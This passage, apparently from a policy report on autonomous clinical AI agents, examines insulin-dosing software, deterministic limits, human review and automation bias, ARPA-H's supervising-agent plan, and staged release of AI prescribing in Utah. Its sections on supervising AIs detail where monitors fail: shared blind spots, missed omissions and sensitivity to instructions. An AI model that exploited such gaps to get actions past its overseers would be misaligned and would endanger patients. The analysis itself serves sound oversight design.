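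The Stanford "landmark clinical trial" in UpDoc's announcement tested an earlier system. Nayak and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 people with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the other 16. The trial finished on December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and UpDoc's founders started the company three months later, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). Vakili calls the assistant a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". The result supports frequent dose changes by voice under a doctor's rules, but it can't show how often the current product mishears a number.

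### A correct rule and a wrong number

Mishearing matters because the dosing rule accepts whatever the model puts on the form. Innolitics considers this the main risk of the design, because the model may extract the wrong facts but is unlikely to invent a dose.

Suppose a patient takes 40 units of long-acting insulin, and her doctor has set a maximum of 60. This invented rule adjusts her dose every three days:

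| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | 4 units less |
| 80 to 130 | None |
| 131 to 180 | 4 units more |
| Above 180 | 8 units more |

She says "one hundred and thirty", which is within her target range, but the model records 230. The rule works as written, but because the reading is wrong, it raises her dose from 40 units to 48, which could push her blood sugar too low overnight.

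| Limit | Effect on this error |
|---|---|
| Reject readings outside 20 to 600 | None, since 230 is a common reading |
| Cap each change at 20% | None, since 48 is exactly 20% more than 40 |
| Cap the dose at 60 units | None |
| Average the last three readings | Halves the increase. If the other two were 128 and 126, the average is 161 instead of 128, and the dose rises to 44 |
| Compare with a connected meter | Catches it |
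| Read the number back to the patient | Catches it if she notices |

The two caps on dosing limit the harm from the mistake but don't detect it. If the model had recorded 530, the patient would still have received 48 units. The caps work less well when the same error recurs. If the model recorded every "one hundred" as "two hundred", her dose would rise to 48, then 56, then the maximum of 60, within six days of the first increase. Averaging wouldn't help, because all three readings would be wrong.

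Read-back is more promising. The patient can check the number against the meter in her hand, even if patients may be poor judges of whether a dose is right. The software has to read back the value it has stored, because a model that composes the question might ask "Was that 130?" after writing 230 on the form. For the same reason, the app should display the dose directly from the dosing component, since the model could change 48 to 84 when relaying it.

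People also get used to saying yes when asked to confirm a reading. If the model misrecorded 1 spoken reading in 200 and patients caught nine in ten of those errors, 1 reading in 2,000 would still be wrong. Among 100,000 patients reporting daily, that would be 50 wrong readings a day, though many would make little or no difference to the dose.

Other errors are more dangerous or harder to catch:

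- The patient says 62, which is low enough to need sugar at once, and the model records 162. The rule adds 4 units, well within both caps. Read-back may fail here too, because low blood sugar can cause confusion.
- She says 230 and the model records 130. She stays on too little insulin, and no cap on increases can detect an increase that never happened.
- She gives a reading taken after breakfast and the model labels it as fasting. The number is correct, so reading back only the number would reveal nothing.
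- She mentions feeling "a bit shaky last night, but fine now", and the model records no symptoms. A lock like UpDoc's would never engage.

In the last case, the model has made a small clinical judgement about what counts as a symptom. It could make a larger one if the patient asked whether to skip her insulin because she wasn't hungry. A fixed dosing rule wouldn't stop the model from answering, so the manufacturer would also have to restrict the conversation, for example by sending every such question to a clinician or answering it with approved text.

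UpDoc can connect directly to a glucose meter, so the patient doesn't have to say the reading aloud. In September, Pennic (2026) reported in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* that the FDA has also cleared an app that relies on continuous sensors to adjust injected insulin. Sensors make their own mistakes, such as reading falsely low when someone sleeps on them, but engineers can measure how often this happens.

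Separating the conversation from the dosing also nearly makes an action-level audit possible. If the software saved the recording, an investigator could show that the patient said 130, that the model wrote 230 and that the rule turned 230 into 48 units. The investigator still wouldn't know why the model misheard her, but would know why the dose went up, which nobody could fully establish for the Tuesday diuretic.

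### Limits on the actions themselves

Some companies leave a clinical decision with the model and put fixed code around it. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, has described this arrangement for prescription renewals. The model decides whether a renewal is safe, and ordinary code confirms that the prescription exists and that the dose and schedule match it. Someone who tricked the model still couldn't obtain a new drug. But the model could approve a renewal that had become unsafe, and its reasons would be as hard to audit as those of any other language model. A regulator told that a product has a "deterministic" component therefore needs to ask which decision that component makes.

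An approved drug list is the simplest limit of this kind. UpDoc supports 14 insulins, and Utah's pilots also restrict which drugs an AI may handle. A list in ordinary code will stop an agent from ordering any other drug, even if a malicious note in the chart contains instructions to do so. The agent could still choose the wrong drug or dose from the list. For example, any sensible list for heart failure would include furosemide, which the agent could still order at the wrong dose.

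A manufacturer could also allow only reversible actions, but cancelling an order doesn't always undo its effects. The cardiologist could have put the patient back on 40 mg of furosemide on Wednesday, but if she fainted and broke her hip on Thursday, nobody could reverse that. Insulin degludec, one of the insulins UpDoc supports, keeps working for more than 40 hours after an injection. A more useful test is whether somebody would notice a mistake and correct it before it did lasting harm. By that test, a small increase in a diuretic might qualify if the patient weighed herself and took her blood pressure every morning, but not if her next check was in a month.

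Mandatory escalation requires the agent to hand certain cases to a clinician. Fixed rules work best for this when the danger is known in advance, as with low blood pressure. The rules must also escalate cases with missing data, because a chart with no blood pressure reading would otherwise pass a check for low blood pressure. Staff then need time to handle the escalated cases. If a clinic had 1,000 patients who each needed one dose decision a week, and a fifth of them had a systolic pressure below 100, a rule that escalated those cases would send staff 200 a week. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work.

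### A scope of practice for software

A hospital needs to record which of these limits apply to which task. Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice", borrowing the term for the set of procedures a nurse or other professional may legally perform. It lists what a system may do and under what conditions. Applied to the heart-failure agent, it might contain entries like these invented ones:

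| | Changing furosemide |
|---|---|
| Permitted without approval | One change a week, between 40 and 80 mg daily |
| Required conditions | Systolic pressure of at least 100, measured that day; normal kidney tests within two weeks |
| Must escalate | Fainting, breathlessness at rest, or any missing measurement |
| Forbidden | Starting or stopping any drug |

Liu and Liu pair this with an "autonomy safety case". Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail use safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Liu and Liu's version would link each permission to evidence from the place where the agent works and state the remaining risks. For the furosemide entry, a hospital might show that the blood pressure rule passed every test and that home readings reach its charts within the hour. It would also have to admit that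 a nurse could type a reading into the wrong patient's chart.

The local evidence matters because the same product can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. If a hospital's readings took two days to reach the chart, for example, the rule would be checking an old blood pressure. A regulator that authorises a product for a whole country can't verify this for every hospital, but it could require each hospital to verify it.

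Liu and Liu also want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. For example, if the link to home blood pressure monitors broke, the agent could drop from A3, where it changes doses within set limits, to A2, where a cardiologist approves each change. Software could make that switch without anyone analysing the model.

Liu and Liu offer no evidence yet that any of this makes patients safer. Their examples show how to classify systems, and they call for independent studies of whether reviewers would agree on the classifications, how much work the process would create and how it would affect care. They also stress that more autonomy is optional, so a system may reasonably stay at A1 or A2. Readable rules alone don't determine a system's level. UpDoc's dosing is deterministic, but it would probably count as A3 wherever patients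 receive new doses before a clinician has seen them.

### What tight limits cost

Doctors already adjust long-acting insulin with simple tables, so UpDoc's designers could put one into software. Heart failure treatment is harder to write rules for because patients often take drugs from four classes. If each drug came in five doses, there would be 5⁴ = 625 combinations, even before accounting for blood pressure, kidney function or potassium. A manufacturer could write readable rules for the diuretic alone, but patients would then have to wait for a doctor to adjust their other drugs. UpDoc will face the same difficulty with the heart-failure agent it is developing for ARPA-H.

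Rules also leave unused much of what a language model can infer. Suppose the patient with swollen ankles mentions that she has been taking ibuprofen for her back. Ibuprofen makes the body retain fluid and weakens diuretics, so the best response may be to stop the ibuprofen and keep the furosemide dose unchanged. A capable model might well identify this, but if the form has no box for over-the-counter painkillers, the rule will raise the dose.

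One compromise is to let the model act only to make treatment more cautious. It could block an increase or call a nurse because of the ibuprofen, but it could never order a dose that the rule hadn't produced. Its unexplained judgements could then cause delays and unnecessary calls, but not an overdose. Delay can be dangerous too, particularly for someone with fluid in her lungs, so the manufacturer would still have to test how often the model blocked a dose the patient needed.

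For conditions with good simple rules, patients may lose less than it seems if a language model is kept from making the clinical decision. Vakili attributes the Stanford result to how often prescriptions were adjusted, which was five times as often for patients with the voice assistant as for the others. "It's not particularly mysterious," he told Healthcare Innovation. If he is right, much of the benefit came from changing the dose every few days instead of every few months, which doesn't require a language model to make any treatment decisions.

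Companies will probably want to loosen the limits. Steptoe expects each new product to let the model make a little more of the decision. The 510(k) route could make this easier, because a manufacturer can cite UpDoc as the older product for comparison, just as UpDoc cited d-Nav, and a third company can then cite that manufacturer's product. Each step might look small, and there might be no clinical trial at any of them. The FDA would have good reason to refuse the 510(k) route the first time a model, rather than a rule set by a clinician, chooses the dose.

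## Can a human reviewer or a supervising AI replace the missing audit?

A cardiologist who saw the Tuesday order before the pharmacy did could have opened the chart, noticed the blood pressure of 98/60 and refused the order without knowing why the model chose 80 mg. A reviewer can judge whether an action fits the patient's record and the guideline, whether a measurement is missing, and whether the patient needs something else more urgently.

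But a reviewer can't tell whether the agent chose a sensible dose for a good reason. Suppose the nurse's old note had led the agent to double the dose of a patient who was retaining a lot of fluid and had a blood pressure of 135/85. The cardiologist would have rightly approved the order, and the agent would have gone on giving old notes too much weight. Review can protect the patient being treated, but it often doesn't correct the fault that could harm later patients.

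It also matters when the person looks:

| When a person looks | What this can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Harm from that action | It takes time for every action, and reviewers get used to agreeing |
| Afterwards, at all actions or a sample | A repeat of the mistake | The patient may already have taken the drug |
| When an alarm goes off | Harm from that action, if the alarm holds the order back | Nobody looks at a mistake that sets off no alarm |

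Approval in advance keeps an agent at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. The other two arrangements let it act at A3, which would make it useful at night or in a county with no cardiologist, but they protect patients less. A Friday review of the Tuesday dose would have come a day after the patient fainted. If staff checked 5% of 1,000 dose changes a week, and 0.5% of the changes were harmful, they would see about one harmful change every four weeks and miss 19 others.

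### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is large in experiments. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

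In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan to test whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

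According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI. Blinded assessors gave the physicians with error-free advice an average score of 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval, 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

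The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the control group rather than bad advice harming the others. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure a baseline. Their 457 American clinicians diagnosed 73% of written cases correctly unaided, and their accuracy fell by about 11 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Visual explanations of the predictions didn't eliminate the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the baseline. It adds that people defer more as advice gets harder to check, which is a problem for anyone reviewing an agent that has taken ten steps to reach an order.

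In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answers with citations and could revise their own answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the AI's answers may have been more plausible in the 23 cases with a supportive citation. Still, a reviewer might well be more likely to approve a bad order if the agent attached the clinic's diuretic protocol to it.

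Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record, although they had to go through clinicians first.

Real errors will also be rarer than those in experiments, which may make them harder to catch. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of packed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. If 1 in 200 doses is dangerous, a cardiologist approving them could miss dangerous doses for the same reason.

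### Time and practice

Careful review works, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 dose changes a week would spend 75 hours reviewing them, or roughly two full-time jobs. Checking a dose should be quicker than editing a note, but a reviewer who took only one minute would have time for little more than opening the chart.

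AI drafting also doesn't reliably free up time for review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it and didn't consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change may explain the drop. But a cardiologist who only approves diuretic doses gets less practice at choosing them, and might be worse at catching errors after five years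 than on the first day.

### What makes review better

Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The order also matters for AI reviewers. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model and a clinician each listed diagnoses. The model's list included everything on the clinician's in 48% of cases when the model answered second and in 3% when it answered first. But deciding first takes reviewers as long as working without AI, so a hospital could use this method only for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous ones.

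A warning can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to the Pakistan trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light would also be green for a wrong suggestion if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

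A reviewer who finds an error has to do more than reject it. Chen and colleagues took 150 first errors from their replayed cases and let the same AI system continue from each one. Telling the system only to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%. But new potentially unsafe decisions soon followed 30.2% of the corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. So a cardiologist who overrules an AI system should tell it the right dose and then check its next decision especially carefully.

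### ADVOCATE's supervising agent

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) asks applicants for a supervisory agent, a second AI system that checks the first. The overarching goal is "to get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve a model's outputs before they take effect. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that "more automation is preferred" for both systems.

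The supervisor would read what patients write and what the heart-failure agent proposes, then let each action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would stop it and switch it to a safe mode. Warraich, the programme's manager, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. In the same article, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety".

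ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026, with up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. UpDoc, one of the three teams building heart-failure agents, plans to check every action its agent proposes against rules written by clinicians. Stanford University is building the supervising AI. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials at its hospitals and clinics. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

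Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing than the last. A filter looks for outliers, a screen applies rules, and an auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. For the Tuesday dose, the filter might compare it with the doses of similar patients, the screen might apply a rule on low blood pressure, and the auditing agent might compare the whole chart with the guideline. Doubling furosemide from 40 to 80 mg is common, so the filter would probably pass it. If the supervisor approved whatever passed the first two stages, the auditing agent would never examine the dose, and the patient's safety would depend on whether somebody had written the blood pressure rule.

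The auditing agent's reasons would help a clinician check its objection to an action. But those reasons are also generated text, and they would not explain why the heart-failure agent proposed the action.

All of this is still a plan. Under ARPA-H's timetable, the first independent evaluation starts nine months into the programme and uses synthetic patients. The second starts at month 21 and compares the agents with cardiologists, using real people or simulated patients. The large randomised studies comparing the agents with usual care run from month 24 to month 39, after the teams' 24-month deadline for applying to the FDA. Unless the teams run substantial trials of their own before then, the FDA could receive applications for autonomous heart-failure agents before anyone knows whether the agents keep patients out of hospital.

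ARPA-H's targets also need tighter definitions. By the end of the second year, the heart-failure agent's serious error rate should be under 3%, and the supervisor should be more than 95% successful at judging the agent's accuracy. If "successful" means the share of verdicts that are correct, a supervisor that approved everything could pass, because it would be right about at least 97% of actions. A better target would be the share of serious errors the supervisor catches. If it caught 95% of them, the serious error rate would fall from 3% to 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, close to the rate of severe prescribing errors that Avery and colleagues found in English general practice.

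ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervising AI as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status for methods that companies can rely on when they develop and evaluate devices. That status suits a tool that scores an agent during testing, but a supervisor that blocks prescriptions for real patients takes part in their treatment. The FDA may well want to assess such a supervisor as a device, or as part of one.

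### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful and that the supervisor and a clinician each miss 20% of those. If their misses are independent, the share of actions that are harmful and get past both is

0.5% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02%

Now suppose that 10% of the harmful actions are invisible to both, and that each still misses 20% of the rest:

0.5% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.068%

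More than three times as many harmful actions reach patients. Further checks barely help if they have the same blind spot, as the figures per million actions show:

| Number of checks | Harmful actions that get through if misses are independent | If 10% are invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Two | 200 | 680 |
| Three | 40 | 536 |

Part of the gap is because each check alone now misses 28% of harmful actions instead of 20%. If the 20% miss rate that testers measured had already included the invisible actions, about 556 harmful actions would get past both checks, still nearly three times the number expected if the checks failed independently.

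Language models are likely to share blind spots because companies train them on much the same text, including outdated medical advice, and tune them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grew more similar as models became more capable, so better models may make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching one another's. A supervisor that agrees with an agent flags nothing, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that their agreement can't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

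Two AI systems can also fail together because a case is hard. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A supervisor can miss things because of incomplete data too. If the 98/60 reading never reached the chart, neither AI system would have it, however differently they were trained. A supervisor with its own connection to the patient's blood pressure monitor would be a more independent check than one built on a different model but reading the same chart.

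ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to train it independently of the heart-failure agent. But the agency doesn't fund either team to build a new foundation model, so both will start from existing models, possibly the same one. The same hospitals will also supply both teams with records. Even with independent training, the supervisor could therefore make the same mistakes as the agent.

A clinician may be a better partner for an AI agent than a second AI would be. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled doctors' errors. They propose that before adopting a tool, each hospital have clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately and measure how often both are wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent,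 both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The hospital finds 1.5%, so the model misses about twice as many of the clinicians' errors as its accuracy suggests.

### How to test a supervisor

The most direct way to test a supervisor is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct runs of clinical tasks in a simulated health record and made 416 copies, each with one error added. Six openly available models judged whether each run was safe. Ghafouri also wrote a checker that applied fixed rules.

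| Planted error | Caught by a majority of the AI judges | Caught by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% |
| Required lab result never looked up | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 90% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 85% | 100% |
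| Lab result misreported | 35% | 70% |
| All 416 errors | 87% | 71% |

Together, the judges and the rules caught 97% of the errors. That supports Stanford's plan to combine them, although Ghafouri wrote both the errors and the rules, and real agents will make mistakes that no rule covers. Adding more judges helped much less, because they mostly missed the same errors. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together about 0.85, on a scale where 1 means flagging every faulty run and no correct ones. Individual judges also had surprising gaps. MedGemma, the only one with medical tuning, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine.

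The judges' reliability depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. They became reliable only when they could also see what the agent had done and what the health record had returned. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing misreported results. A supervisor should therefore read the chart directly and form its own view before seeing the agent's explanation, if it sees one at all.

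False alarms can undermine a good supervisor. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine if 1% of actions contained an error, and about 14% if 0.5% did. At the lower rate, a clinic with 1,000 dose changes a week would get around 30 warnings, about four of them real. Checking those is much less work than reviewing every change, but staff who dismiss 26 false alarms a week may start dismissing the real ones too.

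Supervising AIs may be weakest at catching omissions, which Chen and colleagues found to be the most common fault in the AI systems they tested. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note, but the better version of this method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. Ghafouri's judges were much better at catching skipped lab tests, probably because the tasks were short and the instructions made clear which test the agent needed.

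A supervisor's score also depends heavily on its instructions. *One note in three* (2026), by the same team, used AI models to verify suspected errors in notes from three commercial products. Changing only the instruction raised the share the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A regulator would therefore need to keep the instructions and model version of both the supervisor and the agent unchanged, and have the pair retested when either changes.

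These tests would be slow if they used only real cases. To show that a supervisor misses fewer than 5% of harmful actions, testers would need it to catch all of about 60 harmful actions. If 0.5% of actions were harmful, clinicians would have to review about 12,000 to find that many. It would be much faster to plant errors in a shadow deployment, where no order reaches a patient. People who didn't build the supervisor should choose the errors, because its builders would tend to plant ones they had already designed it to catch.

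## Can a system be released in stages while its safety is still being learned?

A regulator with doubts about a clinical agent doesn't have to choose between keeping it off the market and letting every clinic use it. In a staged release, a small group of patients gets the agent first, and doctors check everything it does. If the results meet conditions that somebody wrote down beforehand, more patients join and the agent acts with less review. An invented plan for the heart-failure agent might look like this:

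| Stage | Patients | Review | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | A cardiologist approves each dose change before it takes effect | Cardiologists reject fewer than 2% of the changes, and none of those was dangerous |
| 2 | 1,500 | A cardiologist reviews each change within a day | No serious harm linked to a dose change in three months |
| 3 | All suitable patients | A cardiologist reviews a weekly sample | None, but one serious harm returns the agent to stage 1 |

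Stage 1 keeps the agent at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. From stage 2 it is at A3, so a patient could take a dangerous dose before anyone reviews it. Most of the evidence that stage 2 is safe therefore has to come from stage 1, where the changes that cardiologists reject show what the agent would have done alone. The conditions need to be in writing before the first patient joins. Otherwise, a company that has promised investors a national launch could dismiss each bad result as bad luck.

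### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying staged release with real patients. On January 6, 2026, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI asks patients a few questions before renewing their existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). Deseret News (2026) also lists asthma inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

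Utah's AI prescription pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed physician reviews every decision before it reaches a pharmacy, and in the second, physicians would review decisions only afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Hooper Lundy reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

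The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send the state a monthly report. Doctronic must give the number of requests the AI approved and refused, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints, any harm it learns of, and its benchmark results for each phase. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

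Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update after about three months, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most outcome measures for later.

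*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the medical licensing board, gives more early results. Clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the AI generally erred towards caution. The state had removed one drug from the list, tightened its requirements on health records and arranged for a third party to check Doctronic's data. It also had about 40 proposals for new pilots to consider.

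These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the AI would do alone. A physician authorised every renewal, so the lack of serious incidents reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's. The rate at which the AI matched physicians' decisions is also a weak measure when most decisions are approvals, because a system that approved everything would score well. Doctronic's AI evidently doesn't approve everything, and the agreement sensibly calls for separate figures on approvals and refusals. The most useful of these would be how often physicians overruled the AI's approvals.

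In January, Deseret News reported that Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure appears to come from the company's own 2025 study of 500 online urgent-care consultations. Planning treatment in those consultations is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter on April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board argued that people with medical backgrounds should review such projects before they start, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden this duty, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

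The board argued on clinical grounds that no refill is purely routine, because each one requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works (quoted in Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'*, 2026). An objection in Drug Topics (2026) gives an example. Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

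The state answered the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state refused to suspend the pilot, finding the platform to be "operating safely at the standard of care", as Hooper Lundy reports. It also gave these reasons:

- Practising specialists had vetted the safety plan before launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.
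- Physicians were still reviewing every refill, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States.
- The state had no stake in the outcome and invited the board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed Utah's medical board in May. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that in July the board still wanted the pilot halted.

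The state has the better argument about the first phase. A physician who reviews a request can refuse it, or ask for a blood pressure reading before deciding, so patients are probably about as safe as with an ordinary remote refill. That argument doesn't justify the second phase, when patients may have taken the drug before a physician reviews the request. The AI must then detect when a patient's circumstances have changed, which it can do only if it has the relevant information.

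The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record. It compared the pilot with ordinary practice, where doctors often renew prescriptions on incomplete information too. The comparison is reasonable, but a doctor who knows the patient may remember things that aren't in any record.

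The pilot is on less secure legal ground federally than in Utah, because the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore has no FDA authorisation and depends on the agency not intervening.

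### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions. A patient with acne can get a treatment without seeing a doctor. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the AI chooses from a fixed list of products applied to the skin, excludes oral drugs and refers cases it is unsure about to physicians. The exclusion matters because isotretinoin, an oral acne drug, can cause severe birth defects.

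The pilot began on October 5, and physicians' oversight loosens in stages, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026):

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Check a weekly sample |

Utah also has agreements with Legion Health and August AI. August AI is running another renewal pilot, with a system designed to detect when a person needs to step in.

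### What 500 clean cases can show

Suppose that Nolla's physicians review all 500 patients and find no harmful prescription. By the rule of three, that would rule out a true rate above about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. But if the AI wrote a harmful prescription for 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one among 500 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

So an AI with that fault would have a 61% chance of reaching the weekly samples with a clean record. The table gives the chance of a clean record for other rates and stage sizes, assuming that cases are independent and that reviewers catch every harmful prescription.

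| True rate of harmful prescriptions | 100 cases | 250 cases | 500 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 8% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 74% |

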